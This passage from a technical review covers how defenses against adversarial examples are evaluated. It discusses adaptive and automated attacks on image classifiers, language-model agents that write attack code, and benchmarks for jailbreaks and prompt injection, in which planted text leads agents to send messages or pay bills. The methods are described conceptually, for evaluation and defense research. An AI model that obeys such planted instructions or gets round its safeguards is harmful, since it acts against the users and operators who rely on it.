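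To understand the remaining 15% accuracy, Tramèr and colleagues removed the deletion and reconstruction and attacked the classifier alone. They couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, although it hadn't been trained on adversarial examples and an ordinary network would have fallen to zero. Its gradients also formed recognizable shapes, as those of adversarially trained networks do. Training on damaged and repaired images apparently does make a network somewhat more robust, as the inventors had believed, but much less than their figures suggested.

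AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of ME-Net, a randomized defense by Yang and colleagues, to 26.3% in the version with adversarial training. The hand-built attack left 32%, which was probably an overestimate of robustness, although the two attacks may not have been tested on identical networks. Without adversarial training, the hand-built attack was stronger, leaving less than the 18.2% that AutoAttack left.

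Asymmetrical adversarial training initially looked the most convincing of the thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues expected it to resist their attacks. It had a simple design, its original evaluation used a sensible adaptive attack, and images optimized to raise a detector's score looked like the right class. Attacking with the better loss reduced the accuracy of the version described above to 37%. It reduced the accuracy of a second version, which combines an ordinary classifier with the detectors, from 30% to 11%. Both figures allow the model to reject 5% of ordinary images.

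They had reason to believe these figures were close to the truth. Doubling the steps to 200 and adding ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point, and nothing in the design seemed likely to mask gradients. The training teaches the detectors of wrong classes to reject an altered image but doesn't teach the detector of the correct class to accept it, so they suggested that training all the detectors on altered images might produce a more robust model.

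### Defenses that adjust to each image

Some defenses run a small optimization for every image they classify, which may search for a correction to the image or adjust the network's weights before classification. Researchers call these adaptive test-time defenses. "Adaptive" here describes the defense and is unrelated to adaptive attacks.

The difficulty for an attacker is that the defense responds to each change. If it adds a correction r(x) to the image, the model computes f(x + r(x)), and the gradient becomes

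$$\nabla_x L\big(f(x + r(x)), y\big) = \big(I + J_r(x)\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u = x + r(x)}$$

where I is the identity and J_r describes how the correction reacts to the attacker's change. An exact calculation has to go back through every step of the defense's search, with the same risk of vanishing gradients as in PixelDefend. If the correction exactly cancels very small changes, then J_r = −I and the gradient is zero, even when a larger change within the budget would get through. An attacker can leave J_r out, which amounts to BPDA, but then the direction may be poor.

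Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested a representative selection of such defenses for image classification. None was significantly more robust than a static defense, which applies the same fixed network to every image. Some were less robust than the network they were supposed to protect and took more computation for each image. The researchers still consider the approach promising and added steps for testing it to the 2019 checklist.

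As with Mixup inference, a fair test compares the defended model with the same network without the defense, because a test-time defense that starts from a strong adversarially trained network will score well even if it adds no robustness.

Diffusion-based purification, of which DiffPure is the best-known example, is another way of cleaning each image. The defense adds enough random noise to drown out the attacker's small change, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noisy images back into clean ones through many small steps), and classifies the result. An attacker has to deal with both the long chain of calculations and the randomness.

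Earlier evaluations of defenses that purify images with a diffusion model used flawed or approximate gradients through the model and purified each attacked image too few times. According to Talluri's review of the literature on testing defenses, Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that the robustness of these defenses collapses when the evaluator handles both problems correctly. A second group reached the same conclusion with a separate testing method, DiffHammer.

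The number of purifications matters because a single run is weak evidence of how a randomized model behaves. Suppose an altered image fools the model in 30% of runs. An evaluator who classifies it once has a 70% chance of recording a failed attack, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

Kassis and colleagues found that purification fails even when the defense purifies each image many times and takes a majority vote. Voting would nearly always give the right answer in this example, so their attack must have made the wrong answer the most common one for many images. That is a more serious failure than an occasional unlucky run. Talluri recommends at least 50 runs per image in future tests. If the true failure rate is 30%, the estimate for a single image still has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, though these errors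 largely average out over a whole test set.

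## Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

The attacks on k-WTA and the other twelve defenses took expert work, and few researchers can do that much for every new paper. An evaluation standard needs a procedure that anyone can run. AutoAttack is such a procedure, but it doesn't adapt to the defense. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the particular defense.

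"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" argues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses it studied, though some techniques worked on several. This is a good argument against any fixed attack, but a much weaker one against a program that tries many strategies and keeps whichever works best. Such a search looks feasible because the thirteen attacks used only known techniques.

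Deciding what to try is harder to automate. In one version of asymmetrical adversarial training, an ordinary classifier picks a class, and the detector for that class then accepts or rejects the image. The defense's inventors attacked it by fooling the classifier first and then raising the highest detector score among the wrong classes. If the classifier now answers "dog" but the horse detector has the highest score, the attack keeps raising the horse score, even though only the dog detector affects the outcome. The obvious fix, raising the detector score of whatever class the classifier currently predicts, wastes effort whenever the prediction switches from one wrong class to another, so Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class at the start and kept to it.

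A program could compare these three losses easily, by running each and counting the adversarial examples. But someone has to think of them first.

### Searching through known techniques

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, turned the experts' trial and error into a search. They took existing adaptive attacks apart and sorted the pieces into three groups:

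- **Changes to the model.** The program can delete a layer whose input and output have the same size. It can also apply BPDA, using either the identity or one of two small learned networks as the smooth stand-in.
- **Attack algorithms.** There are eight, including FGSM, PGD and the components of AutoAttack, with settings such as the number of steps, random starts and averaging over the defense's random choices.
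- **Losses.** These can be targeted or untargeted, and can use the model's scores or its probabilities. One of them copies the scores of an ordinary image, like the attack on The Odds are Odd.

Their program, Adaptive AutoAttack (A³), needs the defense's code but not its training data. It computes adversarial examples on the changed model and counts only those that also fool the original. The search goes as follows:

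1. Try every possible change to the model with one default attack, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and keep the change that helps most.
2. Test 64 combinations of algorithm, loss and settings on 100 images. A statistical model of the earlier trials suggests which combination to try next.
3. Keep the best quarter, double the number of images and test again, until one attack is left.
4. Set aside the images that this attack breaks, and search for another attack on the rest. The usual limit is three attacks.

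Choosing one attack this way requires testing 64 combinations on 100 images, 16 on 200 and four on 400, a total of 11,200 single-image attacks. Testing all 64 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would require 640,000 such attacks. A³ repeats its search for each defense, whereas AutoAE applies the same finished ensemble to all of them.

Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 defenses, after adding BPDA to AutoAttack so that it could handle operations without a derivative. For ten of the defenses, robust accuracy was 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points lower under A³ than under AutoAttack. The table gives some of the results. The running times for A³ include its search.

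| Defense | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under A³ | AutoAttack, minutes | A³, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading adversarially trained model | 62.80% | 62.79% | 818 | 987 |
| Input transformations (budget 4/255) | 22.30% | 12.14% | 19 | 116 |
| k-WTA with adversarial training (budget 4/255) | 64.91% | 63.56% | 157 | 279 |
| The same, with up to 30 seconds per image and attack | 64.91% | 17.70% | 157 | 3,828 |
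| A detector by Stutz and colleagues (2020) | 77.64% | 39.54% | 101 | 404 |
| The same, with eight attacks instead of three | 77.64% | 26.87% | 101 | 864 |

The two methods never differed by more than 0.08 points on five top models from RobustBench, because all the attacks that A³ found for these models were variants of Auto-PGD. The large gains came on defenses with an unusual component, where one would expect adaptation to matter.

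Yao and colleagues describe A³'s attacks as typically twice as fast as AutoAttack where the two are about equally strong. This leaves out the search. With the search included, A³ took longer on every model, from 1.2 to 24 times as long. The k-WTA rows also show how misleading a tight time limit can be. With the usual limit of at most three seconds per image and attack, A³ seemed to confirm AutoAttack's figure, but with 30 seconds the accuracy fell by another 46 points. (AutoAttack did not get the extra time, so the comparison in that row isn't quite fair.)

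The search can settle some questions that an expert would otherwise have to guess at. In one test on thermometer encoding, BPDA left 18.5% accuracy when it used the identity as a stand-in and 3.7% when it used a learned two-layer stand-in. For a defense based on JPEG compression, the identity worked best because the learned stand-ins overfitted to the few images available. On another model, most of a ten-point gain came from deleting a layer that obscured the gradients.

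Techniques in A³'s collection had already broken many of these defenses, so breaking them again is weak evidence that A³ can break new ones. Yao and colleagues therefore made three comparisons with hand-built attacks outside the search space.

Against the Stutz detector, the best hand-built combination reduced accuracy to 31.6%. A³ did worse than this with three attacks and better with eight. The loss it found was similar to the one Stutz and colleagues had designed.

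On k-WTA at 8/255, Yao and colleagues removed the gradient estimator that had reduced accuracy to 0.16%. A³ found another attack, which left 2.31%.

The hand-built attack on "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" reduced the defense's robust accuracy to 0%, while A³ reduced it to 3.07%. A³ selected a rather weak version of PGD, which got past the detector because it didn't make the model overconfident.

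These results are impressive, but only the Stutz detector was a real test of whether a search could replace an expert's judgment. AutoAttack alone had already reduced accuracy to 5.40% on the k-WTA network and 6.25% on the defense from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength".

Enlarging the collection adds fairly little search time. When Yao and colleagues made the search space four times as large by adding useless attacks and losses, A³ took 1.5 times as long to find equally strong attacks. But they acknowledge that the collection will always be incomplete and that experts will still have to design new kinds of attack. The 2020 conclusion is therefore too broad. A program can automate the tuning and much of the choice among known techniques, but A³ can't use a defense's paper or code to devise a loss outside its collection.

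### Agents that write the attack

A language model can read a defense's code, and *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) describes an early attempt to use one to automate adaptive attacks. Carlini described the attacks to GPT-4, which wrote all the attack code, sometimes faster than he could have. The attacks showed that AI-Guardian, a defense that had just appeared at a leading computer-security conference, was no more robust than an undefended model. The experiment automated only the programming, because Carlini still decided which attacks to try.

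*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can carry out an entire adaptive attack. The agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. It gets the code of a defense, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and has to return altered images that the defense misclassifies.

To collect defenses, the team started with 612,495 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv over ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to about 10,000 on adversarial machine learning, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might propose a defense. They then dropped papers that didn't link to code and read the rest, which left 211 defenses that differed enough from each other. They included only one or a few versions of adversarial training, since the same attack would probably work on all of them.

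Then they tried to run the code. Most of it still didn't work after a few hours of effort, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 more from a Google self-study course that rewrites published defenses as briefly and clearly as possible for people learning to attack them.

A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy. A program can easily check this rule, but it doesn't measure whether the defense's original claim was true. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 40% counts as broken even if its inventors claimed only 40%. The standard adversarially trained model that Croce and Hein re-tested with AutoAttack kept just over half its clean accuracy, so it would not count as broken. A perfect attacker would therefore probably score below 100%.

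The team also warns that breaking an entry does not necessarily refute the published defense, because some implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

The preprint of March 2025 and the final version, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at ICML that July, give different best scores:

| Attacker | Version with this score | Exercise defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
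|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Preprint | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | ICML | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | ICML | 87% | 37% |

The best result on real defenses rose from 21% to 37% within a few months. Opus 4 was barely better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises but more than twice as good on real defenses, so a high score on the exercises does not reliably predict success on real defenses.

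### Why research code is harder

Since the exercises are rewritten versions of real defenses, much of the difference probably comes from the code. A research project may have only a few relevant lines among a thousand others, with little documentation. In the preprint's tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old machine-learning library. The agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

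General-purpose coding agents had broken none of the defenses, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that worked in four steps. It had to get the defense to classify an image, make the calculation differentiable, run FGSM and finally extend this to PGD. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the early agents on real code, the number of defenses that got through each step was:

| Step | Defenses remaining, out of 51 |
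|---|---|
| Classify an image correctly | 31 |
| Make the calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Find adversarial examples with FGSM | 13 |
| Break the defense with PGD | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures happened at the first step, before the agent attacked anything. These were ordinary software problems, which also took up most of the work in the 2018 study of ICLR defenses.

The later failures are closer to what Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient that added up the input pixels. The replacement ran without errors but was useless for finding adversarial examples. In the cases where PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Most of its successes probably needed little adaptation once the code was running.

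Giving the early agents the defense's paper did not improve their results and sometimes made them worse. Giving them a published attack on the same defense made no significant difference. Carlini and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents weren't succeeding merely because they had seen the attacks in training. A more capable agent might make better use of a remembered attack, so future tests should include defenses published after the model was trained.

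### Agents in 2026

These scores are old. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the team's public record of attack attempts, covers no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model. The most common reason agents failed in the preprint was that they could not get old research code running, and agents have become much better at this kind of work. In *ExploitGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks within a two-hour limit. Current agents would probably break more than 37% of the real defenses.

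*Claudini* (2026) provides more direct evidence that agents can do part of the expert's work. Its agents designed attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, mostly by recombining parts of those methods and tuning their settings. The thirteen attacks of 2020 were also recombinations, so an agent may not need an original idea to break a typical defense. No one has yet tested how often a current agent can diagnose an unfamiliar image defense without help.

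### What cheap re-testing would change

Independent tests are scarce mainly because they take much skilled work. In the *AutoAdvExBench* preprint, language-model fees ranged from $0.51 per defense for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 for OpenAI's o1. At similar prices, a conference could have an agent attack every submitted defense, and a leaderboard could cover the unusual designs that RobustBench excludes. Developers would still have to supply working code.

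When an agent reports a successful attack, reviewers can use a separate program to check the altered images instead of trusting the report, as in the corrected re-evaluation of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere".

A failed attack is much harder to interpret. Suppose experts could break 80 of 100 new defenses, and an agent breaks 37 of those 80. Experts could still break 43 of the 63 defenses that survive the agent, so surviving it only lowers the chance that a defense is breakable from 80% to 68%. If the agent had broken 75 of the 80, the chance would drop to 20%. In practice, nobody knows how many new defenses the best experts could break, so an evaluator can't calculate this chance.

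*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark in which language models attack other language models over many rounds, found that three attackers together produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best one alone. Testing a defense against only one of them would therefore have overstated its safety.

*APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents, tried the automated attack method from *AutoDojo* (2026), a tool for cheap adaptive testing, on one combination of benchmark and model. The method did little better than the original attacks, so the paper left it out of its stress tests. It sensibly did not count this result as evidence of robustness, and it noted that other attack strategies might do better.

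Making automated tests easy to run may also make their results less reliable. Developers who can run the same agent before publication can keep changing their defense until the agent fails, and may produce one that stops that agent but not a better one. An automated evaluator would therefore need to accept results from stronger outside attacks, as RobustBench does.

An agent that tries a thousand attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than a person who tries ten, but even a much better agent couldn't prove that no stronger attack exists. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that their own evaluation of asymmetrical adversarial training was only empirical, because the defense came with no mathematical guarantee.

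## Evaluating defenses for language models

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and makes it produce harmful content, such as instructions for building explosives. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in an email, web page or other text that the model reads for the user, hoping the model will follow them. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which can act on the planted instructions by sending messages or paying bills.

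A model can stop a jailbreak by refusing, but refusing is a poor response to prompt injection. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *PIPETTE* that an agent has to ignore instructions planted in an email and still use the rest of the email to finish the user's task.

The usual measure for both is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. A weak attack makes this rate too low, so a measured rate is only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve.

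Adaptive attacks soon broke defenses for language models, as they had broken defenses for image models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) re-tested 12 language model defenses with adaptive attacks and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

### What carries over from image classifiers

Much of the 2019 checklist applies unchanged. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defense works, in line with Kerckhoffs' principle, and who has plenty of computing power. They consider a defense insecure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. Evaluators still have to attack the whole system, including any filters that screen the model's input and output.

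For agents, the counterpart to checking clean accuracy is checking benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking it. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) report an extreme example of why this matters in *RATION*. One defense they tested, Tool Filter, restricts which tools an agent may use. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, no attack on an agent using Tool Filter succeeded, but the agent completed none of its users' tasks.

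### What does not carry over

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper presented at ICML, argue that security problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field turned to language models. (Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both this paper and the 2025 re-evaluation, so the two are not independent.)

Judging whether an attack has succeeded is harder for language models than for image classifiers, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Early tests searched the model's answer for certain phrases. Most now use another language model to judge the answer, and these judges make errors in both directions. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless, which makes a defense look weaker than it is. A defense can also look stronger than it is if it filters answers with a model similar to the judge, because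 the two miss the same harmful answers. Attacks can also fool the judge, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. But a layperson checking answers can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

Success is easier to define for many prompt injections. If the attacker wants the agent to send an email, a program can check whether the agent sent it.

Jailbreaks also have no natural perturbation budget. Image researchers limit attackers to small changes because a large change, such as replacing a cat with a dog, can change the correct answer. The rule against explaining how to build a bomb holds for every prompt, so attackers may write anything. Without a fixed budget (ε), researchers lack a common setting for comparing two defenses. It is also unclear which successful attacks should count, since a user who gets a model to repeat harmful text that the user typed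 in gains nothing, even though the model has broken the rule.

Automatic search is much weaker on text than on images because words, unlike pixel values, can't change gradually in the direction of a gradient. One standard gradient method makes 256,000 queries to optimize a single short piece of text, while AutoAttack makes at most 9,700 passes for an image. People still do better than programs. On a selection of defenses and tasks, the automated search that Nasr and colleagues used succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in their public competition collectively succeeded every time. This gap may be closing. In February 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, announced an automated technique for jailbreaking the best-defended systems.

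Many of the most important models are closed. Their developers can change them without notice, sometimes to block a newly published attack, and then nobody can repeat the original test. Rando and colleagues add that few open models work well as agents. This is no longer much of an obstacle, because He and colleagues tested their defense on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that completed 93.81% of the ordinary tasks in a standard test set without the defense.

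### Whether the pessimism is justified

One of four opposing views that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the problems look harder only because researchers have stopped studying toy versions of them. On this view, researchers could define toy problems for language models too, such as jailbreaks that may add only a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues would welcome this. They want researchers to state in each paper whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, and they recommend narrow, well-defined problems for the latter. Image research offers mixed support for this advice. The small-change threat model made AutoAttack and RobustBench possible, but a decade of work on it has not produced a fully robust classifier.

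Some argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image classification errors, because a language model only has to avoid certain content, while a classifier must give the right answer for every picture. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

Others argue that developers don't need perfect robustness and can make failures rare enough by combining several safeguards and keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this has protected users, but object that outsiders can't properly test complex, secret systems. Making attacks rarer and harder to carry out is still a reasonable goal for a company running a product, and an evaluation could measure how far the company has succeeded.

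Rando and colleagues allow that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they distinguish this from security in the worst case. If a model used to fail on one hostile prompt in ten and now fails on one in a thousand, most casual attackers will give up, but someone who can automate thousands of attempts will still get through. The claim in the paper's full title that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress" is therefore stronger than its argument.

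### Stored attacks

Standard test sets solve some of these problems by keeping parts of the evaluation the same for every defense. HarmBench provides a fixed list of harmful requests and a fixed classifier that scores the answers. JailbreakBench also fixes the requests and the scoring, and adds a leaderboard and a public collection of jailbreak prompts. Five of the eight people who wrote the RobustBench paper also worked on JailbreakBench. AgentDojo, the usual test set for prompt injection, simulates tools such as a bank account and a workplace chat, and includes 97 user tasks, a set of goals for the attacker and several hand-written injections. AgentDojo doesn't need a judge because its program checks what the agent did in the simulation.

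Fixed tasks and scoring make results comparable, but the stored attacks are a weakness because they were written without knowledge of the defense being tested. A developer can pass such a static test by training a filter to recognize the attacks' style. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public test sets were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

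Even among stored attacks, the result depends heavily on which one the evaluator picks. He et al. ran five stored attacks on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, using the same 420 combinations of user task and attack goal for each. Of the defenses, PromptGuard and DataSentinel try to detect injections, CaMeL plans the agent's actions before reading any outside text, and PIPETTE trains the agent to resist them.

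| Defense | Lowest success rate | Average | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.24% | 33.29% | 46.19% |
| PromptGuard | 0.00% | 10.29% | 31.19% |
| DataSentinel | 13.81% | 23.38% | 33.57% |
| CaMeL | 0.95% | 1.71% | 2.86% |
| PIPETTE | 0.00% | 0.48% | 1.43% |

The paper compares defenses by their averages, which the 2019 guide advises against. Under the guide's worst-case rule, PromptGuard's rate would be at least 31.19%, three times its average.

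Training on a larger collection of attacks does not necessarily make a model more robust. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on injections from two automated generators, one of which had produced 7,132 successful injections and the other 4,282. The larger set led to a less robust agent in three of four comparisons. In one of these, attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the agent trained on the larger set and 27.5% of the time against the other. They attribute this to repetition, because many of the injections were rewordings of the same few tricks.

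Adaptive tests can reuse parts of an existing test set. *AutoDojo* keeps AgentDojo's tasks and scoring but generates new injections for each defended agent. PIGuard, a filter trained to recognize injections, had stopped every stored attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the new injections succeeded 28.0% of the time. Of the five defenses that had nearly stopped the stored attacks on this agent, only Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent may make, remained effective against the new ones.

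Results also depend on the choice of tasks. *AutoDojo* reports much higher attack success rates when the user lets the text determine the action, as in a request to follow the instructions in an email. A test set made up of precise requests will therefore make agents look safer than they are in everyday use.

### How defense papers tested themselves in late 2026

He et al. point out that "adaptive" has two meanings. Machine-learning researchers use it for an attacker who knows how the defense works, while security researchers use it for one who keeps trying and learns from the results. *PIPETTE* calls the informed attacker "defense-adaptive" and the persistent one "iterative-adaptive".

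The paper's threat model assumes a persistent attacker who knows how the defense works, but its main test covers only persistence. Two search programs make up to about 250 attempts at each of 40 tasks. They have access to the agent's actions in each attempt, but not to a description of how PIPETTE works. The table gives the success rates of the stronger program.

| Model | No added defense | Earlier trained defense | PIPETTE |
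|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | built in | 10.0% |

GPT-OSS-20B was trained with Instruction Hierarchy, an earlier defense that teaches a model to prioritize instructions from more trusted sources. The 92.5% success rate for this model was therefore measured with that defense in place.

The column without an added defense shows whether the attack works. On the Llama model it mostly fails even without one, so PIPETTE's 2.5% there is weak evidence that it works. On GPT-OSS-20B, successful attacks fell from 37 in 40 to 4 in 40, which is much better evidence. With only 40 tasks, though, the 95% confidence interval for that 10% success rate runs from about 3% to 24%. The language model that wrote the attacks was also small, with 4 billion parameters, and a better one might have found more. He and colleagues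 used only stored attacks to test seven defenses of other kinds, including CaMeL, so their paper doesn't show how PIPETTE compares with those under persistent attack.

*RATION* comes closer to the 2019 standard. The defense limits an agent's actions according to the user's request and the agent's usual behavior on similar tasks. Du and colleagues gave attackers a description of the defense. They also allowed two iterative attacks up to 200 runs per task, with feedback. They then replayed the resulting attacks on other defenses. The table shows success rates for simulated telecom tasks.

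| Attack | No defense | RATION | Twin Agent | Progent | Tool Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks | 42.3% | 6.4% | 25.5% | 30.5% | 9.0% |
| One hand-written attack on RATION | 9.0% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 7.2% | 3.0% |
| PAIR (iterative) | 64.5% | 12.0% | 41.0% | 51.2% | 24.1% |
| Evolutionary search (iterative) | 42.2% | 15.7% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 14.5% |

Du and colleagues acknowledge that replaying the attacks may understate how vulnerable the other defenses are, because nobody tuned the attacks to them. This bias works against RATION, so its lead under PAIR is probably real. But the figures for the other defenses are only lower bounds on their vulnerability, and later papers shouldn't cite them as adaptive results. Under the evolutionary search, RATION did slightly worse than Tool Filter, but an attack tuned to Tool Filter might reverse that order.

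An attack designed for a particular defense can still be a weak test of it. The hand-written attack was designed for RATION but did worse than the stored attacks, and it succeeded only 9.0% of the time even with no defense. An evaluation using only this attack could have reported an adaptive success rate of 0.6%.

Every successful iterative attack on RATION altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION's threat model assumes an attacker can't change. Under the 2019 guide's rules, such attacks don't refute the defense's claim. Du and colleagues still added a safeguard that restores the original descriptions, tuned the attacks again and got a rate of 1.2% for both. The assumption may not be realistic in every deployment, since an operator who connects tools from outside suppliers may not control their descriptions.

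Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built a stricter protocol into a test set for agents that browse the web. Their adaptive attacker knows the defense's inputs, instructions and decision rules but not its internal weights, and tunes the attack separately for each defense and page. They record whether the agent reaches the attacker's page, interacts with it, and completes the harmful action. A program determines each of these from addresses, actions and server logs, without a judge. The attacker gets only ten rounds per page, yet the average rate of completed harmful actions was about 92% for both kinds of agent tested.

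The limits on attempts in these papers range from ten to about 250, which makes a large difference. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 10% after ten attempts, 87% after 200 and 92% after 250. Real attempts aren't independent, because the attacker learns from each one, but a success rate without the number of attempts is still about as hard to interpret as a robust accuracy without ε.

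### Institutional protocols

Companies also need to decide whether their safeguards are good enough to release a model. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends a process with five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and under what assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards. Some block harmful output, some keep attackers from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
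3. Collect evidence that they work, with outside parties either gathering it or reviewing it.
4. Plan regular re-tests, because new jailbreaks keep appearing.
5. Use the evidence and the plan to justify the claim that the safeguards are sufficient, and let outsiders criticize the justification.

Steps 1 and 3 resemble the threat model and independent re-tests used in image research. But the process is voluntary, and none of the steps sets a maximum attack success rate. AISI accepts results on existing test sets as evidence, alongside automated tests and attacks by experts. A developer could therefore complete all five steps with fairly weak attacks, unless the outside reviewers object.

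AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from May 2025, describes how a developer could set a threshold. A hypothetical developer hires experts to attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort a malicious user would need to get past them, rather than asking whether an attack exists. The developer then uses a second model to predict from this estimate how many people would give up and how much risk remains, and can compare the remaining risk with a limit set in advance.

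This approach suits safeguards that make attacks rarer without eliminating them. But the effort needed for an attack can drop suddenly once someone publishes a working method or automates the search. AISI therefore recommends tracking the risk after release, for example by testing continuously or paying people who report new jailbreaks.

### Whether an AutoAttack for language models is feasible

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) states that jailbreak research has no equivalent of AutoAttack and that designing one is considerably harder. The paper describes training a language model to write jailbreaks and reports that the trained model also works on models and harmful requests it hasn't seen. This generalization would be useful in a standard test, but the training relies on a judge of harmfulness, so it inherits the judge's errors.

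Prompt injection is a better place to start because a program can often check whether the attack succeeded. *AutoDojo* is the closest thing to a standard attack so far. It starts from known injections, and a language model looks at which ones worked, guesses what kind of defense is active and writes a new one. After a fixed number of rounds, the program returns the best of its new injections. An injection x receives the score

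$$S(x) = \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the agent carries out the attacker's task in case } c\big]$$

where C is a set of user requests that all lead the agent to read the same text. The idea is that a real attacker plants one injection without knowing who will read it. This makes the test milder than AutoAttack's worst-case rule. Suppose one injection works for three of five requests and another works for the remaining two. *AutoDojo* would report three successes, while the worst-case rule would count all five. The attacker also doesn't know which defense is running, so its success rates are probably too low for an informed attacker.

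The result also depends on the language model that writes the attacks, which is a harder problem and one AutoAttack doesn't have. Du and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the attacker, while He and colleagues and *PIArena* (2026), a common platform for testing prompt-injection defenses, used models with 4 billion parameters. A standard would have to name one attacker model. If its maintainers never replaced that model, the test would soon be too easy, but they would have to re-test the older defenses after each replacement.

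A shared minimum test for prompt injection seems feasible now. It would have fixed tasks, a named attacker model, a stated number of attempts, and a leaderboard that accepts stronger outside attacks. Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to treat resistance to automated attacks as a target, and recommend that they also try to break their own defenses by hand and make it easy for others to try. A standard test for jailbreaks would first need a more reliable way to decide what counts as success.

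## What a passed evaluation establishes

A defense can pass every test described so far and still be weak, because a failed attack shows only that one search, with a certain amount of effort, did not find an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because claiming it means claiming that no attack works, and evaluators can try only some attacks.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness the more likely it was to succeed against a weak defense. Ten steps of PGD fail against many weak models, so their failure means little. If AutoAttack, an attack tailored to the defense, and several outside groups all fail against a familiar kind of network, a large hidden weakness becomes unlikely. But establishing a lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof, however many attacks have failed.

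### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a particular image alters the model's prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. An image may lack one only because the proof method was too weak, so

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \mathrm{RA}(f) \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

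Exact verification looks for the worst permitted change directly. If z is a class's score and y the correct class, the verifier has to find, for every wrong class j,

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \big(z_y(x+\delta) - z_j(x+\delta)\big)$$

If all these minima are positive, the image has no adversarial example within the budget. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes how current verifiers check this. They first compute a quick lower bound on each minimum. If the bound is too loose to settle the question, they split the problem into smaller cases and compute a bound for each.

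Interval arithmetic, which tracks the range of values each quantity can take, gives the bound that requires the least computation. In the two-pixel cat example (without rounding), the score was m = 5 − 0.8u − 0.3v + 0.1uv, and the model answers "cat" when m is positive. With a budget of 3, the three terms after the 5 can lower the score by at most 2.4, 0.9 and 0.9. The score can't fall below 0.8, so the picture is certified without running an attack.

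| Budget | Lower bound from intervals | True lowest score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | Certified at once |
| 4 | −1.0 | 1.4 | Robust, but the bound can't prove it |
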